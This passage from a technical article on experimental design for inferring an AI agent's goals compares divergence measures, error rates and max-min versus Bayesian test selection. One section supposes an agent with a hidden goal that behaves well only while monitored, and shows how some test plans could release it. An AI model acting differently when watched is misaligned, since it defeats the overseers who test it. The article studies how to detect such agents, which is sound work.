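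| Symmetric KL sum | $\sum(p-q)\log\tfrac{p}{q}$ | 0 to ∞ | Infinite | Evidence per run, added over both cases |
| Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ | $\tfrac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}$ | 0 to ∞ | Infinite if $\alpha\ge1$, otherwise finite if they share an action | Comparing tests for every decision at once |

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain how several of these are related. The Rényi divergence of order 1 is KL divergence, and at order 1/2 it is twice the Bhattacharyya distance. It never falls as the order rises. (They define total variation and the squared Hellinger distance as twice the values given here.)

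### Scores for the three informative tests

The next table applies the measures to tests 2, 3 and 4, with equal priors.

| Measure | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 3 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.051 | 3 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.087 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 3 |
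| Chernoff information | 0.087 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 3 |
| KL, coin true | 0.339 | 0.276 | 0.105 | 2 |
| KL, right-hand end true | 0.339 | 0.577 | 1.06 | 4 |
| Symmetric KL sum | 0.678 | 0.852 | 1.16 | 4 |
| Rényi of order 2, coin true | 0.566 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 2 |
| Rényi of order 2, right-hand end true | 0.566 | 1.61 | 9.21 | 4 |

Every test ranks first under some measure. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) helps explain why. It shows that a large family of measures, including total variation, Hellinger, KL and Jensen–Shannon, can be written as weighted averages of how much a test reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision. The average is taken over decisions with different priors and losses. Total variation counts only the decision in which both goals are equally probable and both errors equally bad. KL gives heavy weight to very lopsided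 decisions, where only overwhelming evidence, such as an exit in test 4, would change the experimenter's mind.

### How fast the error falls

If the priors are equal and $d$ is the total variation distance between the two predictions, the earlier formula for the error after one run, $(1-d)/2$, holds for any number of possible responses. Total variation doesn't determine the error after many runs, as the exact figures for the three tests show.

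| Runs | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.174 |
| 50 | 0.0017 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |

Herman Chernoff found the long-run rate in 1952. Suppose the experimenter runs the same test $n$ times and then names the more probable goal. The chance of being wrong is

$$\mathrm{Err}_n = \sum_y \min\big(P_A\,p_A(y),\; P_B\,p_B(y)\big),$$

where the sum covers every possible sequence $y$ of $n$ responses. The minimum is awkward to work with, so, as Nielsen (2011) explains in *Chernoff information of exponential families*, the derivation replaces it with a power function. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, $\min(a,b)\le a^s b^{1-s}$. Because the runs are independent, the sum over sequences then becomes a product of $n$ identical factors:

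$$\mathrm{Err}_n \le P_A^{\,s}P_B^{\,1-s}\Big[\sum_y p_A(y)^s\, p_B(y)^{1-s}\Big]^n,$$

where $y$ now stands for a single response. The value of $s$ that makes the bracket smallest turns it into $e^{-C}$, where $C$ is the Chernoff information. Chernoff also proved that no decision rule can beat this rate, so

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} -\frac1n\log \mathrm{Err}_n = C.$$

The prior affects only the factor in front, which matters less as the number of runs grows. After many runs, cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 more runs of test 3, 26 of test 2 or 31 of test 4.

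*Applications of Information Theory* (2016) gives an equivalent definition of the Chernoff information. It uses a compromise distribution between the two predictions whose KL divergence from each is the same, and that shared value is the Chernoff information. In test 3, a coin-seeker should take the exit in 2% of runs and its rival in 30%. The compromise is an exit rate of 11%, and observing that rate would favor neither hypothesis. Over many runs, most mistakes happen when the observed rate is close to 11%, and the Chernoff information measures how unlikely this is.

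The rate is less exact when there are few runs. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) describes Efron and Truax's 1968 result that the error also contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. After 50 runs, the upper limit $\tfrac12 e^{-nC}$ is four to five times the true error for all three tests. Test 4 also improves faster at first than its Chernoff information suggests. For roughly the first 80 runs, nearly all its errors come from agents that are heading for the right-hand end but never take the exit, and that error falls by 10% per run instead of the eventual 7%.

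With more than two goals, the pair with the smallest Chernoff information sets the rate. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (Park and Lee, 2026) extends this to decisions that don't require naming the exact goal. If the experimenter will release an agent only if it seeks the coin, confusing the right-hand end with the wall doesn't change the decision, so that pair no longer affects the rate. The prior and the sizes of the losses from wrong decisions don't affect it either.

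### Unequal errors and early stopping

Chernoff information applies when the experimenter wants to reduce both kinds of error together. Stein's lemma applies when one error is much worse, such as accepting an agent that is really heading for the right-hand end. *Applications of Information Theory* presents the two results together. If the experimenter allows a fixed chance, say 5%, of wrongly rejecting a true coin-seeker, the chance of wrongly accepting its rival falls at the rate $D(p_A\,\|\,p_B)$, the KL divergence with the coin goal as the true one. This rate is 0.339 for test 2 and 0.105 for test 4. After 20 runs with the same 5% limit, the experimenter would wrongly accept the rival 1.7% of the time with test 2 and 12% with test 4. Using the other direction of KL would favor test 4, which is good at avoiding wrongful rejections but poor at avoiding wrongful acceptances.

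KL is also the better score when the experimenter can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) shows that, with two hypotheses and a fixed number of runs, repeating the test with the highest Chernoff information reduces error at the best possible rate, and choosing each test in light of earlier results cannot improve that rate. Test 3 is therefore the best choice throughout. If early stopping is possible, the average number of runs is approximately the logarithm of one over the permitted error, divided by the KL divergence from the true hypothesis to its rival. The best procedure then uses test 2 while the coin is the likelier goal and test 4 while the right-hand end is.

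This second result holds only as the permitted error approaches zero. At the 99% threshold used earlier, test 4 needed about as many runs as test 3, despite its higher KL score.

### When one test wins for every decision

An experimenter may not yet know what decision the results will inform. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, showed when one test is better than another for every possible decision, given enough repetitions. Apart from certain borderline cases, this happens exactly when the better test has higher Rényi divergences at every order and in both directions. None of tests 2, 3 and 4 beats another in this sense, so the choice among them depends on the decision, however many times the experimenter runs them. For example, test 3 has a higher Bhattacharyya distance than test 2 but a lower KL divergence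 when the coin goal is true.

In other cases repetition does settle the matter. Mu and colleagues compare a test whose result is a position between 0 and 1 with a test that has two outcomes. In the position test, all positions are equally likely under the first hypothesis, and higher positions are more likely under the second. In the two-outcome test, the outcomes are equally likely under the first hypothesis and have probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 under the second. After one run, the best guess is right 56.25% of the time with the position test and 56.5% with the two-outcome test. After enough runs, the position test is better for every decision. But recording only whether the position was above or below one half would turn it into a two-outcome test with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 under the second hypothesis, which is worse than the other test. It may therefore be worth recording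 exactly where an agent stops, even if a cruder test looks slightly better after one run.

### Designs based on error bounds

Setting $s=1/2$ in the derivation above, instead of searching for the best value, gives the Bhattacharyya bound. Engineers like it because it has a closed formula for bell curves, while the exact error needs numerical integration. Kailath, who introduced the name "Bhattacharyya distance" in signal design in 1967, found that the distance gave results at least as good as the symmetric KL sum, and often better, in the problems he tried.

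In *Finite Horizon Control Design for Optimal Model Discrimination*, Blackmore and Williams used the bound to test whether an aircraft's elevator, the surface that controls its pitch, still responds to commands. Without commands, a working elevator and a broken one look the same. They searched for the sequence of 40 commands over 20 seconds that would minimize the bound, with the elevator angle limited to 0.25 radians. The result guaranteed an error of at most 0.29% in the simulated model, but the aircraft's motion resembled an unstable oscillation, so they constrained its expected motion. A test of an AI agent may need similar limits, since the situation that best separates two goals could also be one where the agent does damage.

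For several goals and a batch of tests, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Err} \le \sum_{j<k}\sqrt{P_jP_k}\;\exp\Big(-\sum_t n_t\,B_{jk}(t)\Big),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of runs of test $t$ and $B_{jk}(t)$ the Bhattacharyya distance between the predictions of goals $j$ and $k$. Chachuat, Sandrin and Pantelides, in *Optimal Experiment Campaigns under Uncertainty Minimizing Bayes Risk*, applied a version of this to a simulated chemical reactor. They wanted precise parameter estimates, but treated the task as discriminating among 1,000 possible sets of parameter values. From 500 candidate experiments, the method planned five parallel runs that used two different experiments, one run twice and the other three times. A conventional design, which maximizes the average precision of the estimates, used three.

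The two plans gave similar precision when the researchers simulated them with 1,000 new sets of values. The main gain was in computing time, which fell from 1,916 seconds to 1,106, and to 178 when the calculation compared each set only with its 20 nearest neighbors. The bound also works for a single run, where the conventional criterion fails because one run is not enough to identify all the parameters. However, if the listed possibilities are so far apart that their predictions barely overlap, the bound is almost zero for every plan and cannot guide the choice.

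Jensen–Shannon divergence also gives lower and upper bounds on the error, but they are wide. For both test 2 and test 3, the bounds on the error after one run are 0.19 and 0.44, so they cannot show that test 2 has the lower error. Daunizeau, Preuschoff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Experimental Design for Comparing Models of Brain Function*, used an approximation of this divergence to plan brain-imaging experiments. The best design depended on the question. Detecting a feedback connection between brain regions required shorter blocks of stimulation than detecting a change in a known connection.

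*Optimal experiment design for model selection in biochemical networks* (Vanlier, Tiemann and colleagues, 2014) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide what to measure and when. For randomly generated linear models, the divergence's rank correlation with the expected change in evidence for the true model averaged 0.91. Vanlier and colleagues then simulated three experiments on four models of a signaling network. The experiment with a high divergence between the true model and each of the three false ones increased the evidence against all three, but the uncertainty was large. They estimated the divergence from samples, and such estimates become less accurate as the number of measurements grows. Some of their estimates were slightly negative, although the true divergence never is.

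### When a small probability is wrong

Suppose the experimenter guesses that an agent seeking the coin would take an exit with probability 0.001, and that an agent heading for the right-hand end would take it with probability 0.10. The table shows how each score changes if the first probability is off by at most 0.001.

| Measure | 0.002 | 0.001 (the guess) | 0.0001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
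| Jensen–Shannon | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Chernoff information | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| KL, coin true | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| KL, right-hand end true | 0.298 | 0.367 | 0.596 | infinite |

When the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, total variation and Jensen–Shannon hardly change, but KL with the right-hand end as the true goal rises by more than 60%. This is why the Box–Hill score is so sensitive to rare actions. Van Erven and Harremoës prove more generally that, unlike KL, the Rényi divergence of any fixed order between 0 and 1 always changes only slightly when the change in the predictions, measured by total variation, is small enough.

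Chernoff information is less stable than Jensen–Shannon. It more than doubles when the small probability changes from the guess to zero, because the best value of $s$ shifts to take advantage of that probability. The Bhattacharyya distance keeps $s$ at 1/2 and rises by only about a quarter. It is also always at least half the Chernoff information, so an experimenter planning many repetitions can use it when the smallest probabilities are guesses.

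Even when the score is stable, the conclusion can still depend on the guessed probability. If the agent takes the exit, the odds shift by a factor of 100 under the guess, but by a factor of 1,000 if the true probability is 0.0001.

### When some actions are close together

None of these measures takes account of how similar two actions are. Stopping one tile from the wall counts as no closer to stopping at the wall than running back to the start does. The Wasserstein distance is different. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other:

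$$W(p,q)=\min_\gamma \sum_{y,y'}\gamma(y,y')\,c(y,y').$$

Here $c(y,y')$ is the distance between two actions, and $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the probability.

The Wasserstein distance can give a high score to a test that provides almost no evidence. Suppose a coin-seeker always stops on tile 49 of a level and its rival always stops on tile 50. One run identifies the goal, but the distance is only one tile. In another level, both agents stop on either tile 0 or tile 100. The coin-seeker chooses tile 100 with probability 0.50 and its rival with probability 0.55. The distance is now five tiles, yet a run provides only 0.0013 nats of information on average. The score also depends on the choice of $c$, which has no effect on the posterior.

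Closeness matters if the observer might confuse neighboring actions or the agent's aim is imprecise, and the experimenter should then build these errors into the predictions. Suppose the observer records the correct tile half the time and an adjacent tile otherwise, with each side equally likely. The information from the first level falls from 0.693 nats to 0.216 because the evidence is poorer. Van Erven and Harremoës show that such blurring can never increase a Rényi divergence. If two actions differ only in wording or in some detail that no goal explains, the experimenter can merge them.

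The Wasserstein distance can still break ties when several tests separate the goals perfectly in theory, since Jensen–Shannon gives all of them the maximum score. If the experimenter doesn't know how imprecise the agent or the observer is, the safest choice is the test whose predicted actions are farthest apart.

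## Combining many goals: averages, worst cases and the prior

With more than two goals, the rule for combining pairwise scores can matter more than the choice of divergence, because a test that separates most pairs well may be useless for one. Expected information gain (EIG) and the Box–Hill criterion weight the goals by their prior probabilities, while other criteria weight every pair equally or use only the worst-separated pair (max-min).

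### Three goals and three tests

Suppose the agent's goal is the coin, the right-hand end or the wall, each with a prior of 1/3. The table gives the probability that the agent takes the marked exit in three new levels.

| Test | Coin | Right-hand end | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The next table shows the tests' scores. The scores for pairs are Bhattacharyya distances, which add up over independent runs and here equal the Chernoff information to three decimal places.

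| Score for one run | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG (nats) | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.030 |
| Box–Hill | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.062 |
| Unweighted sum over the three pairs | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.070 |
| Worst pair | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Chance of naming the wrong goal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Max-min picks test Q, which provides less than a tenth of the information that P or R does. Test P scores zero because it cannot separate the right-hand end from the wall, however well it separates both from the coin. Test Q separates every pair, but only slightly. After one run of Q, the experimenter names the wrong goal 57% of the time, not much better than the 67% error rate of blind guessing.

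### Splitting the trials

Max-min makes more sense for a set of trials. If test $t$ gets a share $w_t$ of the runs and separates goals $i$ and $j$ by $d_{ij}(t)$, the experimenter looks for the shares that achieve

$$\max_w\; \min_{i<j}\; \sum_t w_t\, d_{ij}(t).$$

The best shares here are half P and half R, with no runs of Q. Each test covers the pair that the other misses.

| | All P | All Q | Half P, half R |
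|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and right-hand end | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0.511 |
| Coin and wall | 0.511 | 0.047 | 0.255 |
| Right-hand end and wall | 0 | 0.012 | 0.255 |
| Error after 20 runs | 33.3% | 32.6% | 0.1% |

The worst pair is now about 22 times as far apart as it is under Q. The theory of error rates supports this use of max-min because the worst pair determines the long-run error rate, as it does with a single repeated test. Nitinawarat and colleagues proved that the best plan fixed in advance is the one whose shares separate the worst pair as well as possible. They also gave a three-hypothesis example in which choosing each test based on earlier results beats every fixed plan.

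An experimenter who chooses tests one at a time can get similar coverage from EIG. Suppose the first test is P. If the agent doesn't take the exit, which happens 63% of the time, the coin becomes improbable, and R, which separates the pair that P leaves unseparated, has the higher EIG for the next test (0.367 nats against 0.084 for another run of P). If the agent takes the exit, repeating P has the higher EIG, because the main question is then whether the coin is the goal.

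### One goal against all its rivals

Atkinson and Fedorov extended T-optimality to several models in a second 1975 paper. As Braess and Dette (2011) explain in *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models*, the experimenter takes one model as true, fits every rival to it, and chooses the design that makes the smallest squared difference as large as possible. In the three-goal example, an experimenter who takes the coin as the true goal runs only P, where the squared difference from each rival is 0.8² = 0.64. One who takes the right-hand end as true runs only R. If the wall is taken as true, P separates it only from the coin and R only from the right-hand end, so the best design uses both equally and scores 0.32.

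Braess and Dette point out that it may be unclear which model to take as true. Their version lets each model take a turn and adds up the results with weights,

$$\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}(w),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the T-criterion with model $i$ true and model $j$ fitted to it. The sum has $k(k-1)$ terms for $k$ models, but the experimenter can set some weights to zero. To find out whether a curve is linear, quadratic or cubic, Braess and Dette compare only the quadratic with the linear and the cubic with the quadratic.

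Chernoff's procedure, which the odd-coin experiment used, compares the leading hypothesis with all its rivals. Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak (2020) study it in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*. At each step they find the shares that best separate the leader from its nearest rival, then draw the next test at random according to those shares. They find the shares with a linear program that maximizes a number $z$ while keeping every rival at least $z$ away from the leader. In the three-goal example, the procedure runs P while the coin leads, R while the right-hand end leads, and a random mixture of the two while the wall leads.

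The weakness of this procedure is that the early leader may be wrong, and the tests that best confirm it may be poor at exposing the error. Mukherjee and colleagues derived an upper limit on the average number of runs, with separate terms for the periods before and after the true hypothesis takes a lasting lead. In an example with three hypotheses, two tests and a permitted error of 10%, the main factor in the early term was about 300,000, compared with 3.4 in the later one. A procedure with the best possible long-run rate can therefore start very slowly, although these factors are not predicted numbers of runs. Other researchers have added occasional random tests, or a separate first phase of exploration, to protect against a slow start.

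*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Chernoff's bound for any number of hypotheses, each of which may cover several goals. If the experimenter merges the wall and the right-hand end into one hypothesis, test P is enough even while the wall is the leading candidate.

### Putting pairs on a common scale

Some pairs of goals are hard to separate with any test, and a raw max-min criterion will assign almost all the runs to them. Suppose the candidate goals are the coin, the right-hand end and a slight variant of the right-hand end. Test P gives exit probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and test S gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Only S separates the right-hand end from its variant, by a distance of 0.005, so max-min gives S 99% of the runs. Telling those two apart with a 1% error would take about 530 runs of S, while telling the coin from the right-hand end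 with the same error takes only five runs of P.

Efficiencies reduce the imbalance by dividing each pair's separation by the best that any design could achieve for it. A design that maximizes the lowest efficiency splits the runs equally between P and S, and so reaches at least 50% for every pair. This is still a poor use of the runs if the difference between the variants doesn't matter. Scaling corrects for how hard a pair is to separate, but the experimenter still has to decide whether the pair matters.

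Tommasi applies this idea to KL-optimality, using either a weighted mean of the efficiencies or the smallest of them. In both cases, the experimenter assumes that a larger model containing all the rivals is true. In one example, a yes-or-no response depends on an input $x$ between 0 and 1. The larger model has constant, linear and quadratic terms. The first rival has only the linear term, the second the constant and linear terms, and the third the linear and quadratic terms.

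Testing only at $x = 0$ is the best way to reject the first and third rivals, because they have no constant term and so must predict a probability of one half there. But the second rival can fit any result at a single point, so this design has an efficiency of zero against it. The max-min design puts 62% of the trials at 0, 24% at 0.36 and 14% at 1. Its efficiency is 63% against the first rival and 62% against the other two. The experimenter therefore gives up more than a third of the best possible separation from each rival to get some separation from all three.

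Tommasi also shows that every design that maximizes the lowest KL-efficiency maximizes a weighted mean of the efficiencies, for some choice of weights. Max-min thus replaces the experimenter's weights with the ones that make a high mean hardest to achieve. In the logistic example, these weights are 0.41 on the second rival, 0.59 on the third and zero on the first. In the three-goal example, the half-and-half design is also optimal for an average that gives half the weight to each pair containing the wall.

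### Goals that an average can miss

A prior-weighted average can give too little weight to a goal that is improbable but serious. Suppose a third kind of agent has a hidden goal and collects coins only while someone is monitoring it. The experimenter gives this goal a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between the coin and the right-hand end. In test U, an agent with the coin goal or the hidden goal takes the exit with probability 0.9, and an agent heading for the right-hand end takes it with probability 0.1. In test V, which appears to be unmonitored, the agent with the hidden goal takes the exit with probability 0.9, and the other two take it with probability 0.1.

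EIG is 0.368 nats for U and 0.017 for V, so the experimenter runs U. If the agent takes the exit twice in a row, the probability of the coin goal reaches 97%. An experimenter who stops at 95% would then release the agent without running V, although the probability of the hidden goal has doubled to 2%. Without early stopping, an experimenter using EIG would run V next, because running U again would provide little information. The danger therefore comes from combining an average such as EIG with a small budget or a stopping rule that treats all errors alike.

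Max-min avoids the problem by giving U and V equal shares. A more direct remedy is to account for how bad each mistake is. If releasing an agent with the hidden goal is 100 times as bad as rejecting a true coin-seeker, the experimenter should not release the agent after only two runs of U. One run of V without an exit would lower the probability of the hidden goal to 0.2%, and releasing the agent would become the better choice.

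Unweighted sums have the opposite problem, because a goal gains influence each time it is listed again. When the list contains the coin, the right-hand end and the wall, P and R each separate two pairs of goals. If the experimenter lists eight wordings of the right-hand end that all predict the same behavior, P separates 9 pairs and R separates 16, so the sum strongly favors R. A prior-weighted average avoids this problem if the experimenter splits the goal's original probability among the wordings. Max-min scores every design zero, because no test can separate the 28 pairs of wordings, so the experimenter has to merge goals that predict the same behavior before using max-min.

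*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) raises a related objection. When the unknown is a parameter with a range of possible values, a worst-case design is often close to a combination of the designs that suit values at the edges of the range. If those values are very improbable, protecting against them can greatly affect the design's overall performance.

### How the prior changes the choice

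The table shows how the EIG of the earlier tests changes with the prior, again with the coin and the right-hand end as the goals.

| Prior probability of the coin | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 3 |

When the experimenter gives the right-hand end a probability of 0.95, the most useful result would be evidence for the coin. Such a result favors the coin by 2.33 to 1 in test 2, but by only 1.4 to 1 in test 3. The strong evidence in test 3 is an exit, which would support what the experimenter already believes. Test 2 is the better choice when the coin's probability is below about 0.44, so even a modest disagreement about the prior can change which test to run.

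An overconfident prior does more harm than picking the second-best test. If the agent really seeks the coin, an experimenter who starts with a prior of 0.05 on the coin instead of 0.50 needs another 2.9 nats of evidence to reach the same conclusion, which takes about nine more runs of test 2. The lower prior also makes all the tests look barely worth running, since none offers more than 0.016 nats. An experimenter who stops at 95% confidence would not run any. If the prior on the coin were exactly zero, no amount of evidence could correct the mistake.

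### Designing for a range of priors

Go and Isaac (2022) illustrate the same sensitivity in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*. A doctor can use one of two blood tests for a disease. The first almost never misses the disease but wrongly reports it in half of healthy patients. The second is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. If the doctor thinks the probability of disease is 50%, both tests have an EIG of about 0.22 nats. The first is better if the true probability is higher, and the second if it is lower. If the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst-case EIG is 0.195 nats for the first test and 0.208 for the second, so a cautious doctor would choose the second.

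This argument favors test 2 for the coin and the right-hand end. If the coin's probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, test 2 has a worst-case EIG of 0.069 nats, compared with 0.065 for test 3. EIG is a concave function of the prior, so with two goals the worst case always lies at one end of the range and is easy to find.

With longer lists the search is harder, and Go and Isaac replace it with an approximation. They allow every prior $q$ whose KL divergence from the reference prior $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and keep the averaged prediction $m$ fixed at its value under $P$. The score is then

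$$\min_{q:\,D(q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_g q(g)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid g,t)\,\|\,m(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

Each goal's divergence is computed only once, and finding the worst prior requires searching over only one number. The result is never below the true worst case and exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$. For the range from 0.3 to 0.7, $\varepsilon$ is 0.082 and the scores are 0.082 for test 2 and 0.076 for test 3, so test 2 also ranks first under the approximation. Go and Isaac note that estimating EIG from samples causes errors similar to those from a slightly wrong prior, and in their numerical tests the method also compensated for too few samples.

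A Bayesian deciding alone does not need this caution. Someone who thinks the right prior for the coin is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 believes that the coin has a probability of 0.5, and should run test 3. The worst case is more useful when several people with different priors have to accept the result, or when nobody can say where the prior came from. Someone still has to choose the range of priors, and if it includes a prior that gives one goal a probability of 1, the worst-case EIG is zero for every test.

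### When the predictions may also be wrong

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* allows both the prior and the predictions to be wrong. An imaginary opponent may alter them within a KL budget, and the experimenter maximizes the information gained against the worst alteration. Without a budget the opponent could make the agent's behavior independent of its goal, and no test would be informative. The resulting score is Sibson's mutual information,

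$$I_\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\Big(\sum_g P(g)\,p(y\mid g,t)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Values near 1 express trust in the predictions and give ordinary EIG, and the score falls to zero as $\alpha$ does. The experimenter also updates more cautiously, by raising each likelihood to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, an exit in test 3 favors the right-hand end by 3.9 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

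With this $\alpha$ and equal priors, tests 2, 3 and 4 score 0.043, 0.048 and 0.026, so test 3 still scores highest. The two kinds of robustness give different results because they treat a wrong prior differently. Sibson's score measures how far the experimenter moves from the original prior, so discovering that the prior was wrong counts as information. Go and Isaac's version measures the change from each possible prior instead, so a prior that is already nearly certain leaves little to learn.

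The paper reports simulations in which the data were noisier than the experimenter assumed. When the experimenter divided 100 people between two groups to compare their success rates, the typical error in the estimated rates was 0.106 with ordinary EIG and updating. Some caution ($\alpha = 0.147$) reduced the error to 0.071, but too much ($\alpha = 0.011$) raised it to 0.120. In a linear regression, the researchers tried four smaller values of $\alpha$, and the error with the best design fell only from 0.257 to between 0.247 and 0.256. They describe $\alpha$ as a subjective choice, much like the prior.

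*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) also changes how the experimenter updates, to deal with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. For an AI agent, an outlier might be a run in which it gets stuck for a reason unrelated to its goal.

Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, had used max-min for a similar purpose. Each rival model is only approximately right, so Wiens surrounds it with a set of similar curves and maximizes the divergence between the closest members of the two sets. In an example with 20 measurements and two models of a saturating response, the best design for exact models put every measurement at $x = 0.3$. Allowing small errors spread the measurements over five points, most of them close to 0.3, and allowing larger errors spread them over ten. With the least noise, the first design had a 73% chance of detecting the difference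 if the models were exact. The two robust designs had chances of 65% and 54%, but those figures assume the least favorable errors. For an agent, the same approach would replace repeated runs of one level with runs of several slightly different levels, in case the predictions for the first are wrong.

### Bayesian KL-optimality

A prior can also settle which model to take as true. Tommasi and Lopez-Fidalgo (2010), in *Bayesian optimum designs for discriminating between models with any distribution*, average the two one-way KL criteria. They weight each direction by the prior probability that its model is true, and also average over a prior for that model's parameters. For two fully specified goals the score is

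$$P(A)\,D(p_A\|p_B)+P(B)\,D(p_B\|p_A).$$

With equal priors this is 0.339 for test 2, 0.426 for test 3 and 0.581 for test 4. The criterion selects test 4 for the same reason that Box and Hill's does. Tommasi and Lopez-Fidalgo also offer a standardized version, which divides each direction by its best achievable value. The scores become 0.660, 0.680 and 0.655, so test 3 now scores highest, and in this example EIG selects it too.

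As the prior probability of the right-hand end approaches 1, EIG falls toward zero for every test, but the Bayesian KL score for test 4 rises toward 1.06. The score measures how fast evidence for the true goal will build up, even if the experimenter hardly needs more. This makes it useful to someone who must convince a skeptic, but it doesn't indicate when to stop testing.

For more than two models, *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* sums the averaged divergences over all ordered pairs, weighting each comparison by its importance. In practice the researcher replaces each prior on the parameters with a finite set of values, and the number of fits grows quickly. With ten models and 25 parameter values each, the computer must fit a rival model 2,250 times for every design it evaluates. The paper reports that standard algorithms become slow or fail, and it offers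 a faster one that alternates between choosing the tests and choosing what share of the observations each test gets.

### Choices that remain without a prior

The case for prior-free criteria is that nobody has a well-founded prior over the goals of a trained agent. A max-min design gives a guarantee that holds whichever listed goal is true, and people who disagree about the probabilities can all accept it. Supporters can also point out that the prior does not affect the long-run error rate.

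Even without a prior, a T-optimal design depends on the experimenter's judgment about which model and parameter values to assume, as in the sertraline study. Dette and Melas proposed both a Bayesian and a standardized max-min remedy. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* shows how much a wrong assumption can matter, using an example from estimation rather than discrimination. For a curve that relates a dose to the chance of a response, the best design for a slope of 0.5 has an efficiency of only 5.7% if the slope is 2, because nearly every subject at the chosen doses then responds the same way. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi note that max-min criteria are hard to optimize, because the worst pair can change abruptly as the design changes.

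Max-min is especially sensitive to which goals are on the list. If the list holds only the coin and the right-hand end, test P alone is an optimal design. Adding the wall moves half the runs to test R, however implausible the wall may be. With a prior, the experimenter can give a doubtful goal a small probability, which changes the plan only slightly. Under max-min, every listed goal has full influence, so an experimenter who avoids stating probabilities still makes an all-or-nothing judgment about each goal.

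## Unknown rationality and competence

The tables so far give each goal a single set of action probabilities, but a coin-seeker that plans carefully behaves differently from one that plans poorly. A mistake about the agent's competence can make a test favor the wrong goal.

### The Boltzmann policy

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann policy, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value times the rationality parameter $\beta$. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) uses this policy to infer rewards from behavior, and defines an action's value as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. If two options differ in value by $\Delta$, the odds of choosing the better one are $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to 1. An agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and an agent with a very large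 $\beta$ almost always chooses the best option.

The probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the values. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains, a highly rational agent playing for low stakes is therefore indistinguishable from an irrational one playing for high stakes. Assigning a coin a value of 10 to the agent is meaningless unless $\beta$ is also specified. The experimenter has to put all the goals on a common scale or give each goal its own $\beta$.

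The Boltzmann policy covers only one kind of imperfection, in which mistakes are random and less likely the worse they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't model learning or exploration, so it doesn't suit an agent that is still improving. Other agents have more systematic limitations. The simulated planners that Dubey and colleagues studied looked at most three steps ahead, and some remembered only the last two rewards they had uncovered. An agent may also lack a skill or be wrong about where the coin is. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's beliefs together with its goal. All these unknowns are nuisance parameters, like $\beta$.

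### When failure looks like not wanting

Suppose a coin lies on a high ledge. An agent that can jump that high collects the coin with probability 0.9 if it seeks coins and 0.1 if it is heading for the right-hand end. An agent that can't jump that high never collects the coin. The experimenter assigns a probability of 0.5 to each goal and 0.5 to the agent being able to make the jump.

If the agent misses the coin once, the probability of the coin goal falls to 0.37. After ten misses it is 0.43, because a long run of failures mostly suggests that the agent can't jump. An experimenter who assumed the agent could jump would put the odds against the coin goal at about 3.5 billion to 1 after ten misses.

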